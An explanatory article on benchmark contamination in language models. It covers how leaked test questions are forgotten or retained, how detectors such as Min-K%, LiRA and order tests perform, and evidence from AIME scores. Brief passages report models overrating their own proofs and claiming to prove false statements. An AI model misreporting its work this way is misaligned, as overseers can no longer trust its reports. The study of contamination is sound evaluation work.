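Models can forget test questions if enough new text follows. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model, then continued with clean text. After about 20 further tokens per parameter, the training length that an influential 2022 study recommended, the model still did better on the questions it had seen. After about 100, the advantage was gone, even for questions it had seen 144 times. In *Train Once, Answer All*, by contrast, some of the advantage from 144 copies survived the same amount of further training.

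A larger model also lost most of its gain after further training. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained it on four copies each of four benchmarks. Its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. Continuing with the normal data for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. About 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PiQA, and no significant difference remained on the other two benchmarks.

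Models forget partly because of weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. If γ is the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and λ is the strength of the decay, each step multiplies what remains of an earlier update by 1 − γλ. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% of an update is left after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this calculation predicts.

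Bordt and colleagues infer from the same calculation that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. They estimated this from the training settings rather than by testing what the models remember.

The result is reassuring about a few early copies, but less so about a popular benchmark, which a model will meet throughout training because copies are all over the web. Bordt and colleagues found that models remembered questions best when the copies were spread evenly over the run. When they kept repeating the same 100 million tokens instead of training on new text, forgetting levelled off before the advantage from having seen the questions had disappeared.

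### How post-training can bring it back

A model that appears to have forgotten test questions may still benefit from them later. Kocyigit and Yildirim pretrained four models, with between 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on a further 25 billion tokens, and inserted five copies of GSM8K and MBPP (short Python tasks) into the first 2 billion. Scores jumped when the models were trained on the questions, but by the end of pretraining the contaminated models did about as well as clean ones.

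The researchers then gave both groups clean post-training, using either worked examples or reinforcement learning. The contaminated models regained a lead of about 2 to 4 points in nearly every case. Training on similar problems seems to have made the stored information usable again.

Each of these gaps is small compared with chance variation. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so for two models that solve about half of them, the standard error of an unpaired difference is just under 2 percentage points. Together, the gaps are stronger evidence because nearly all of them are in the same direction across different models and both subjects. However, the published error bars do not include variation between training runs.

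After post-training on worked examples, the contaminated models had an extra advantage only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K problems, and on HumanEval, which the researchers had not inserted. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the inserted questions also served as good training data. If so, the formula's p rises along with m, and part of the higher score reflects ability the model gained from the leak.

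## How contamination is detected

Testers of a commercial model have to infer which test questions were in its training data, unlike researchers who insert the questions themselves. The testers' methods depend on whether they can see the training data, the probabilities the model gives to each word, or only its answers.

### Searching the training data

A developer can search its own training data for test items, usually by comparing n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. A program looks for each of a test item's n-grams in the training data and flags the item if it finds enough of them.

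This search can miss a paraphrase. For example, the test question "A train leaves the station at noon and travels at 60 kilometres per hour. How far has it gone by half past two?" has 23 words, so it contains 16 eight-word sequences, and a verbatim copy would match all of them. The training data might instead contain "At 60 km/h, what distance does a train cover between 12:00 and 14:30?" This version has the same answer, 150 kilometres, but shares at most two consecutive words with the original, so the search would find nothing. Searching for two-word sequences would catch the paraphrase but also flag a huge amount of harmless text.

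Lighter edits may not prevent detection. In their survey of contamination, Chen and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence programming task with another sentence added in front. An eight-word search would still find the task, because the original sentence is intact.

Undetected paraphrases of test items in training data can raise a model's score substantially. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues in which training on reworded test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4.

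To find paraphrases, developers can compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, and the usual measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A pair counts as a match if its cosine similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. The threshold is hard to set because changing the speed in the train problem from 60 to 75 would change the answer but barely change the embedding, while a very free paraphrase might fall below the threshold. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, caution that such overlap is hard to estimate and interpret even with full access to the training data.

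A canary string is a unique marker that the makers of a benchmark put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. Outsiders can prompt a model for the string, and if the model produces it, the benchmark's files were probably in the training data. But people often copy questions without the string, and a developer who wants to train on the test can remove it. A model may also have learned the string from a page that discusses it without including any questions. The AIME was written for students and has no canary string.

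### Reading the model's probabilities

Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the text it was trained on. Membership inference uses this to estimate whether a particular text was in the training data. It requires the model's token probabilities. Anyone can compute these for an openly available model, but many commercial services restrict them.

The simplest detector, often called Loss, takes the average log-probability of the tokens. Its weakness is that some texts are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them. Min-K% Prob, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks only at the least likely tokens, because an unseen text usually contains a few that surprise the model. If L is the set of the k% least likely tokens in a text x, the score is

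$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i \in L} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Suppose a text has ten tokens and k is 20, so only the two least likely tokens count. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.04, the score is the average of their natural logarithms, −4.6 and −3.2, which is −3.9. If training has raised the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.3, the score is −1.4. A text counts as seen if its score is above a threshold. Testers should set the threshold using texts of the same kind that they know to be seen or unseen, but they rarely have such texts.

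Another detector, LiRA, takes the text's log-probability under the tested model and subtracts its log-probability under a reference model that has not seen the text. This keeps text that is easy for every model to predict from looking memorised. The tester needs a suitable reference model, ideally one trained on similar data.

Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen leaked item above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

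Evidence of contamination that is too weak to judge a single item can add up over a whole test. A method called LLM Dataset Inference combines several membership scores for each item, then checks whether a suspect set scores higher on average than a set the model has not seen. The comparison is reliable only if the two sets are alike, since any difference in style or difficulty can look like contamination.

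Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried this method and two others on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. One experiment tested whether OLMo 2, whose training data is public, had trained on each of six sets of questions from three benchmarks. At all three model sizes, Dataset Inference correctly flagged the one set that OLMo 2 had trained on but wrongly flagged two others. It was right in 12 of 18 cases, whereas labelling every set "not trained on" would have been right in 15.

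The other two methods are designed to work without a matching unseen set. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates artificial text for comparison, but a typical benchmark is too small to train a good generator. CoDeC puts another item from the same test in front of each question. The extra item usually helps a model predict the question, so if it often makes the predictions worse, the model may have been trained on the test. CoDeC gave nearly the same scores to sets used in a model's training and to similar unseen sets. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend it only for comparing many models on one test.

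### Testing the order of the questions

A benchmark file lists its questions in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to find it more probable than any other. Oren and colleagues turned this into a statistical test in 2023. The tester measures the log-probability of the whole file in its published order, does the same for M random shuffles, and calculates

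$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffles at least as probable as the published order}\}}{1 + M}$$

If none of 199 shuffles is as probable as the published order, p is 1/200, or 0.005, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 for a positive result. The test needs no unseen questions for comparison, and it limits false alarms without assumptions about how the model works.

This test detects only copies that preserve the order of the questions, so it misses questions that leaked one by one or in a shuffled file. It also suits AIME poorly because the problems get harder from first to last, so even a model that was never trained on an exam might assign its published order a higher probability than a shuffled one.

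### Judging by the answers alone

If a service returns only text, a tester can give the model the first part of a question and ask for the rest. Golchin and Surdeanu also name the benchmark in the prompt, and they count an exact or nearly exact continuation as contamination. Researchers have tested Qwen models with truncated questions, and OpenAI has probed coding models for similar signs of recall.

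A match between a model's continuation of a test question and the original text is strong evidence of contamination only if the missing part is hard to guess. Many AIME problems end by asking for m + n, where m/n is a fraction in lowest terms, and any model familiar with the contest could supply that ending. A match on specific numbers or names is more convincing. Failure to continue the question is weak evidence against contamination, since a model may remember an answer without being able to recite the question, and developers can train models not to reproduce text.

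A tester can also compare scores on questions from before and after the training cutoff, the date after which no new text entered the training data. OpenAI reported no contamination when GPT-4 did well on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. But Zhang, Klyman and colleagues note that GPT-4 solved all ten problems in a set from before 2021 and none in a more recent set. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, describes a similar comparison by Narayanan and Kapoor, in which GPT-4 regularly solved "easy" problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after it. Because both groups had the same difficulty label, memorisation is a more likely explanation than harder questions.

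Smaller drops in score on newer questions are harder to interpret. The new questions may be more difficult, and the stated cutoff may not cover later stages of training. One year's AIME has only 30 problems, so for a model that solves about half of them, the difference between two years has a standard error of 13 points. The score would have to fall by about 25 points to be statistically significant.

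Rewriting the questions gives the tester more control. If a model has memorised the answer to a problem about a train, changing the train's speed should expose this, because the memorised answer will now be wrong. The tester compares scores on the original and rewritten versions and treats a significant drop as a sign of contamination.

But rewritten questions may also be harder. The new numbers might not divide evenly, or a paraphrase might be less clear. Roig cites *GSM-Symbolic*, a study of school mathematics problems in which adding one irrelevant clause lowered scores by up to 65%. Such a clause could also mislead a model that had never seen the originals, so the drop shows a weakness in reasoning but not necessarily memorisation. Angulo and colleagues suggest that testers decide on the changes before scoring and report margins of error, and they call a drop larger than chance would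 explain "evidence, not proof".

A model known not to have seen the original questions can help show whether a lower score on rewritten questions is due to memorisation or to the new questions being harder. If this model loses 8 points on the rewritten questions and the suspect model loses 12, memorisation accounts for at most 4 points of the suspect model's drop. This estimate is rough, because a change in difficulty can affect strong and weak models differently.

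In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) show the value of comparing a contaminated model with a clean one. They inserted reading-comprehension questions into a small model's training data in several forms and trained matching models without them. Exact copies left the strongest signal, followed by paraphrases. Inserting only the answers also seemed to leave a signal, but the comparison with the clean models showed that this signal came from ordinary drift during training.

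### Detection in reasoning models

Most of these methods predate models trained to reason at length. In October 2025, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tested ten detectors on deliberately contaminated models. The researchers leaked half of the questions from each of six benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and two years of AIME, and used the other half for comparison. Because outsiders never see the reasoning used in training, the detectors had to score the models' own responses.

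In the first part of the study, the leak happened while an ordinary model was learning to reason. The researchers fine-tuned it on worked solutions that included the leaked questions, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on clean problems. The table shows the average AUC of four of the detectors on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after the reinforcement learning. Max-K% is like Min-K% but uses the most likely tokens.

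| Detector | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Loss | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Min-K% | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Max-K% | 0.70 | 0.52 |

Several of the other detectors were close to chance from the start, including one that tests for verbatim recall and one that measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary.

Contamination raised the model's scores by 8.8 points on average before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the model still scored about 7 points higher than a clean model, so it had not forgotten the leaked questions. Reinforcement learning weakened the signal of contamination by making the probabilities of the model's answers to leaked and unleaked questions more alike. Further fine-tuning on clean examples did not have this effect.

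In the second part, the researchers took four models that could already reason and, as the last step, fine-tuned them on the leaked questions with full written-out reasoning. Scores rose by an average of 3 to 12 points, but no detector had an average AUC above 0.66 for any model. The models' confidence had risen by a similar amount on the leaked and unleaked questions. They seem to have learned ways of reasoning that carried over to similar questions, so looking for unusual confidence on the leaked ones no longer worked.

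The models had at most 14 billion parameters. The AIME results are noisy because each compares only 15 leaked problems with 15 others, so the AUC of a detector no better than guessing has a standard error of about 0.11.

### Detectors designed for reinforcement learning

The study did not determine whether other signs of contamination remain detectable after reinforcement learning. This training tends to make a model solve a problem it has practised in the same few ways, and newer detectors look for that loss of variety.

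Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, introduced Self-Critique. The model solves a problem, then sees its own solution and has to find a different one. For every token of both solutions, the detector calculates the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about what to write next:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

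Here v runs over all possible next tokens. This gives one list of entropies for each solution, E₁ and E₂. The detector pads the shorter list with zeros, calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists and multiplies it by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. A high score suggests that the model keeps following one solution path it learned in training. In experiments with two models that had seen half of the test problems during reinforcement learning, Self-Critique had average AUCs of 0.70 and 0.64, while detectors based on ordinary probabilities were mostly close to chance.

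Self-Critique still needs some token probabilities. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, use only the text of the answers. Their method, Min-kNN Distance, samples several solutions to a problem and measures the edit distance between each pair, meaning the share of the text that would have to change to turn one into the other. It records each solution's distance to its nearest neighbour and averages the k smallest of these distances:

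$$\text{Min-}k\text{NN}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} \text{NN}_{(t)}(x)$$

A low value suggests that the problem was in the training data. Across eight models, this method had an average AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.51 for Self-Critique. But for four of the models, the unseen problems came from different sources, including AIME, than the seen ones. Harder problems might produce more varied solutions whether or not a model has trained on them, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the method's score.

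Other researchers examine the model's internals. *LaRA* (2026) compares how the model's layers represent seen and unseen problems, which requires access to its parameters. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on questions from a mathematics test leaves a far stronger trace than reinforcement learning on them. This fits the earlier results, since only fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce a given text.

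The most realistic test so far is much less encouraging. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) note that earlier experiments had usually trained models repeatedly on small, narrow datasets, which makes individual items easier to detect. They instead trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on about 2.5 million varied examples, using fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. They held out a random part of the data, so the seen and unseen examples were alike.

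The best of the twelve detectors in the main comparison, a variant of Min-K%, had an average AUC of 0.529. Min-kNN Distance scored 0.509 and Self-Critique 0.504. As a check, the researchers also trained classifiers that used only the text of the examples. The best of these reached 0.52 to 0.53, so access to the model gave the detectors almost no advantage.

These results concern ordinary training examples that the model saw only once or a few times. A popular benchmark with hundreds of copies on the web might leave a stronger trace. But for a benchmark with a few copies among millions of other examples, later work has mostly confirmed the pessimistic view of detection from October 2025.

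### How large a leak can go unnoticed

A detector that finds nothing may simply be too weak. Shihab and colleagues estimate the smallest share of leaked items that a test of average scores is likely to detect:

$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\,\sqrt{m}}$$

Here m is the number of items, and e is the gap between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores. The constant 2.486 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the leak and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

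If the scores of seen and unseen items follow bell curves of the same width, the AUC determines e. The table applies the formula under this assumption to three AUC values reported above.

| Detector's AUC | AIME (30 items) | HumanEval (164) | GPQA Diamond (198) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 (LiRA after fine-tuning) | 26% | 11% | 10% |
| 0.70 (Min-kNN Distance) | 61% | 26% | 24% |
| 0.529 (best in *WildTrace*) | none | none | none |

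With an AUC of 0.70, a tester would probably miss a leak of a tenth of GPQA Diamond. With an AUC of 0.529, the tester would probably miss even a leak of the entire test, because the formula would still require about 580 items. These figures are rough, since Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small samples. The formula also assumes that the tester knows exactly how clean items score, which in practice has to be estimated.

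Identifying the leaked questions is harder still. Suppose 20 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions leaked, and a tester sets a detector with an AUC of 0.70 to wrongly flag 5% of the clean ones. Under the same assumption, the detector would flag about four leaked questions and about nine clean ones. Removing the flagged questions would do little to correct the score.

### What developers disclose

Developers could settle many of these questions by publishing their training data or their own measurements of overlap. In a survey first released in October 2024, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues reviewed the main models of 30 developers and found adequate information for only nine. Four of the nine had open training data, and the developers of the other five (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple) had published an analysis or described how they filtered out test data. Google's description for Gemini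 1.5 Pro lacked the necessary detail, and they found no analysis for the remaining 20, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2.

The survey set a low bar. It did not judge whether a developer's method was any good, and GPT-4 passed despite the Codeforces results.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, a worse result than in the earlier count. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the index leaves out several developers with open data and may apply a stricter standard. But OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer appear in both, and all four were rated adequate in the earlier count and inadequate in the newer one.

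Angulo and colleagues examined a broader range of disclosures in 41 documents from AI developers and evaluation researchers. They distinguished five ways for information about an answer to reach a model: through the question itself, the source it was written from, later news of the outcome, many similar questions, or a search during the test. None of the documents addressed all five. The two raters often disagreed about which of the five applied to a given test, so even a developer willing to disclose everything would have no settled standard to follow.

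## Evidence from competition mathematics

Contamination is easier to study with the AIME than with most tests. A new set of problems appears every February, so a model released before then cannot have trained on them. Students' scores on the same problems show whether one year was harder than another.

### The 2024 and 2025 papers

Balunovic and colleagues checked whether models had seen the 2024 AIME by plotting each model's 2024 score against its 2025 score. For comparison, they drew a line through the human scores at the same quantile in each year, such as the scores that beat 90% of entrants. If students at some quantile scored 50% in 2025 and 55% in 2024, a model that scored 50% in 2025 should have scored about 55% in 2024. A 2024 score of 70% would be 15 points higher than expected.

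Most models were 10% to 20% above the line. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in November 2024, had the largest excess, at nearly 60%. Balunovic and colleagues do not specify whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the expected score. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 33.3% on the 2025 papers. If the two years were about equally hard, an excess of 60 points would put its 2024 score near 93%, far above the 74% that OpenAI had reported for o1. A relative excess of 60% would put it near 53%, which is more plausible but still about 20 points above its 2025 score.

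DeepSeek's R1 is closer to the typical case. *PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a study of physics problems, lists a score of 79.8% for R1 on the 2024 AIME. Balunovic and colleagues measured 70.0% on the 2025 AIME, which appeared the month after R1. Some of the difference may come from the testing conditions.

Not every model scored lower on the newer problems. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME, and Balunovic and colleagues found that it scored 81.7% on the 2025 AIME. The two tests may have used different versions of o1, but the higher score on unseen problems suggests that memorisation contributed little to the earlier score.

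An excess of 10 to 20 points could be chance for any single model, because each year has only 30 problems. Most models show the excess, but they all answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent results would be. If the 2025 problems happened to be unusually hard for models, all their scores would fall. The human line corrects only for what people find difficult, and models have different weaknesses. Across four contests in 2025, models solved an average of 69% of number theory problems but only 49% of combinatorics problems.

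Balunovic and colleagues made the same plot for the 2024 and 2025 HMMT contests and found a much smaller discrepancy than for AIME. They suggest that HMMT is less prominent and so less likely to be in training data. A general mismatch between human and model strengths would probably have affected both contests, so contamination is the best explanation for the AIME result.

### Near-copies of the 2025 problems

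A new contest can still contain questions that have appeared before. Balunovic and colleagues looked for earlier versions of the 2025 problems using OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, and found similar questions online for eight of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems. For example, the first AIME problem asks in which bases b the number b + 7 divides 9b + 7, a question someone had already posted on Quora.

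Balunovic and colleagues conclude that the eight problems with online versions were mostly easier ones and did not affect the overall results. Eight problems are worth 27 points, so the effect could have been large, but GPT-4o averaged only 3.5 correct answers on the whole contest and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only one, so they must have missed most of the eight. Stronger models may have made better use of the online versions, but they would probably have solved the easier problems anyway.

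### How Qwen models completed truncated problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for more direct signs of memorisation in Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They gave each model only the beginning of a problem, then counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word and how often its continuation contained the correct answer.

The table shows the results when the models saw the first 60% of each problem. MATH-500 is the set of 500 problems mentioned earlier, and the LiveMathBench collection used here is the May 2025 version. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B is about the same size as the Qwen model.

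| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: completed the problem | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: gave the answer | Llama 3.1-8B: completed the problem | Llama 3.1-8B: gave the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 43.4% | 0% | 1.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of more than half of the MATH-500 problems but none of the problems from 2025, which appeared after its release. If the model were just good at guessing how contest problems continue, it would have completed some of the new ones too.

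Models can guess some endings correctly when they see more of the text. Given the first 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 56.7% of the AIME problems from 2024 and 16.7% of those from 2025. Llama completed 13.3% and 10.0%. Many AIME problems have standard endings, so a completion rate of 10% to 17% probably doesn't indicate contamination.

These experiments also give a rough estimate of how much memorisation raised one model's AIME score. With 16 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 18.3% on complete problems from the 2024 AIME and 14.2% when it saw only the first 40% of each. The beginning of a problem rarely contains enough information to solve it, so memorisation could account for about three-quarters of the model's score, though the model might have solved a few of the memorised problems anyway. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 6.9% with the complete problems and 0% with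 the first 40%.

Later training can hide this kind of memory. The Instruct version of the same model, which Alibaba trained further to follow instructions, averaged 12.3% when given the complete 2024 problems but 0% when given only the first 40% of the text. In the next generation, the base version of Qwen3-14B completed a third of the 2024 AIME problems from the first 60% of the text, while the version with further training completed none. Most frontier models are available only after such training, so researchers can learn little about them from this test.

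### Why random rewards seemed to improve reasoning

Contamination also misled researchers about how models learn. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's mathematics scores even when the rewards were random or wrong. If Qwen's reasoning had really improved, correct answers would hardly matter for training, because almost any reward could bring out abilities the model already had. However, the same methods did little for Llama.

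Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on MATH-500. One version gave each answer a 50% chance of reward, whether or not it was correct. Another rewarded the model for matching the most common wrong answer. Both noticeably raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Llama's accuracy either fell or hardly changed.

Much of Qwen's improvement came from recovering accuracy lost to the prompt format, not from better mathematics. Before training, it scored 72.2% without the standard chat format and 50.6% with it, as the base model had not learned that format. Training with the odd rewards mostly brought the score back towards 72.2%.

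To test whether memory explained the rest, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, which they called RandomCalculation. It combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in calculations of 1 to 20 steps. Qwen cannot have seen these problems before. Many answers are long decimals that a model will rarely match exactly, so the correct reward depended on how close the answer was:

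$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100 and the model gives 102, it loses the full 0.5 for the absolute error and 0.01 for the relative error, which leaves a reward of 0.49.

The researchers trained on 700 problems and tested on 300 others, with separate experiments for calculations of five and ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random and wrong rewards produced small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, and these largely disappeared on the ten-step problems. When the researchers reversed the rewards, so that better answers earned less, performance collapsed.

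Wu and colleagues also explain how random rewards could strengthen memory. The training algorithm, GRPO, discourages updates that change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, here 20%. If a token starts with a probability of 0.5, the algorithm tends to pull it back when it rises above 0.6 or falls below 0.4. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the algorithm only pulls it upwards, when it falls below 0.68. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens even likelier. On MATH-500, Qwen already gave high probabilities to the numbers in its answers.

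The wording of the answers fits this explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between Qwen's answers before and after training with random rewards was 0.60 on MATH-500 but only about 0.25 on RandomCalculation.

These results give good reason to distrust gains on MATH-500 and older AIME papers for Qwen models. They are weaker evidence about the cause. RandomCalculation is plain arithmetic, whereas MATH-500 requires a model to understand a problem and choose a method, so the two tests differ in more than contamination. A model can also be confident in an answer because the problem is easy, and the algorithm would reinforce that confidence in the same way. Newly written problems in the style of MATH-500 would be a better comparison.

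### A lower score on new problems with another cause

A large drop in scores on new problems can have causes other than memorisation. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) tests a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The model scored 58.5% on 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, but 36.7% on the 30 problems from 2025, which appeared after its training cutoff.

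The model often got stuck in its reasoning and never reached a conclusion. The researchers limited each attempt to 10,000 tokens and compared the attempts that finished with those that did not.

| | AIME 1983–2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that finished | 62.0% | 36.7% |
| Accuracy when finished | 90.3% | 100% (11 of 11) |
| Accuracy when unfinished | 6.6% | 0% (0 of 19) |
| Overall accuracy | 58.5% | 36.7% |

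If the model had finished only 36.7% of its attempts on the older problems, with the same accuracy as before on finished and unfinished attempts, it would have scored 0.367 × 90.3 + 0.633 × 6.6 = 37.3%, almost the same as on the new problems. The lower finishing rate can therefore account for about 21 points of the 22-point gap.

Oladri and colleagues attribute the 6.6% accuracy on unfinished attempts to partly remembered answers. These account for about five correct answers out of 200, or 2.5 percentage points of the overall score. But memory could also have helped the model finish attempts, by letting it recognise a familiar problem and settle on a method sooner. The study did not test this, so it does not rule out a larger effect of memory. The older contests may also have been easier.

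The testing conditions probably made the model get stuck more often. The researchers always took the most likely next token, which DeepSeek advises against because it can cause repetition, and some attempts might have finished if allowed more than 10,000 tokens. Because there were only 30 new problems, the true gap could be from about 3 to 40 points. The study covers one small model, but it shows why testers should check how attempts fail before blaming contamination for a lower score.

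### A correct answer after incorrect working

Developers can search their own training data, and Anthropic found AIME problems in its data. It describes the case in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's tests that was released with the model. In one problem, a subset of the 15 divisors of 2025 is chosen at random, and the student must find the probability that its least common multiple is 2025. The answer is m + n, where m/n is that probability in lowest terms.

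Claude correctly counted 27,904 suitable subsets out of 32,768. It then subtracted 1 for the empty set, which its count had already excluded. The resulting fraction, 27,903/32,768, is in lowest terms, so adding its numerator and denominator should have given 60,671. Claude instead wrote 237, which is the correct answer to the problem because 27,904/32,768 simplifies to 109/128, and 109 + 128 = 237.

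Anthropic considers this a sign of memorisation. It found that reworded AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by models had remained in the training data. The company had removed documents that had at least five exact matches to a test's questions and answers, or that shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a test. Such filters can miss text that is formatted differently from the test.

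Balunovic and colleagues found eight near-copies, one of which was a forum discussion about counting sets with the same least common multiple. A model could have learned the method for this problem from that discussion, but a general method would not explain how Claude reached 237 from the wrong fraction.

The example also shows Claude's considerable ability, since it did all the difficult work and made only one small mistake at the end, which it probably corrected from memory. Contamination may usually help strong models in this way, adding a few points by correcting occasional slips, while most of their answers would have been right without it.

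Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 99.79% on the 2025 AIME, though Anthropic warns in the system card that contamination may have inflated the score.

### New contests and written proofs

The evidence for real ability is strongest on problems that cannot have been in a model's training data. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 AIME, but the contest took place in February and the model came out in April, so its training data may have included the problems. Ruling out memorisation completely requires a model whose training ended before the contest.

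Proof contests are also harder to pass from memory, because graders check the argument and a model cannot earn full marks by recalling an integer. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Three language models graded the proofs, and people then reviewed all the solutions.

The human review matters because models can overrate their own work. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave its own proofs 85.7%, but their final score was 74.4%. The panel as a whole was more reliable, with scores within 0.6 points of the final ones for the three models whose grades the researchers list in detail.

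GPT-5.5 was also released after this contest, but Claude Mythos Preview achieved a similar score without that advantage. It scored 97.6% on the 2026 USAMO, which took place after its training cutoff, according to *Section 6*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for the model. Two of the three graders were Anthropic models, which could have biased the grades in its favour. However, the score used the lowest of the three grades, so one inflated grade could not have raised it.

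MathArena's researchers submitted AI solutions to the official jury of the December 2025 Putnam Competition, a proof contest for American undergraduates. The models were available when the contest took place, and the jury knew it was grading AI work. A DeepSeek model, running in a system designed for writing proofs, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human entrants.

These results also show that a near-perfect AIME score reveals little about the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored nearly 100% on the 2025 AIME but 47.0% on the 2026 USAMO, less than half of GPT-5.4's score. Memorisation may have raised its AIME score, but the AIME is also much easier than the USAMO.

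Skill in contests also does not make a model's proofs trustworthy. In another MathArena test, researchers altered statements from recent papers to make them false and asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming to have proved the false statement in 72% of cases, compared with 38% for GPT-5.4 and fewer than 5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Questions from new research papers

Research papers are another source of new problems. For the ArXivMath test, MathArena's researchers had a language model write questions from the abstracts of papers that appeared between January and April 2026. Each of the 103 questions has a definite answer, such as a number or a formula. The model checked that the answers did not follow from earlier work, and a researcher then reviewed the questions.

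According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 answered 74.1% of these questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 67.0%, without web search or other tools. GPT-5.5 came out in April, so its training data probably contained few of the papers. Remembering known methods still helps a model, as it does mathematicians, but a model cannot recall a result that was not in its training data.

These results are for the best models of 2026, so they are weaker evidence about how o1 or R1 answered AIME questions in 2024 and 2025, when scores rose the most.

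### How much of the rise memory can explain

The 2025 AIME gives the best estimate for that period because several important models came out just before it. Balunovic and colleagues measured 11.7% for GPT-4o and 86.7% for o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. Neither model could have trained on the contest, so leaked copies of it do not explain the 75-point rise.

GPT-5.2 later reached 99.0%, a total rise of about 87 points. Leaked copies could have contributed only to the last 12 points, about 14% of the rise. Their true share is probably lower, because the later models were also better at mathematics.

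The near-copies could raise this limit somewhat. In the worst case, o3-mini solved all eight from memory and GPT-4o solved none of them. On the other 22 problems, o3-mini would have scored 82% and GPT-4o 16%, a rise of 66 points. GPT-5.2 would have scored about 99%, so memory could explain at most a fifth of the total rise.

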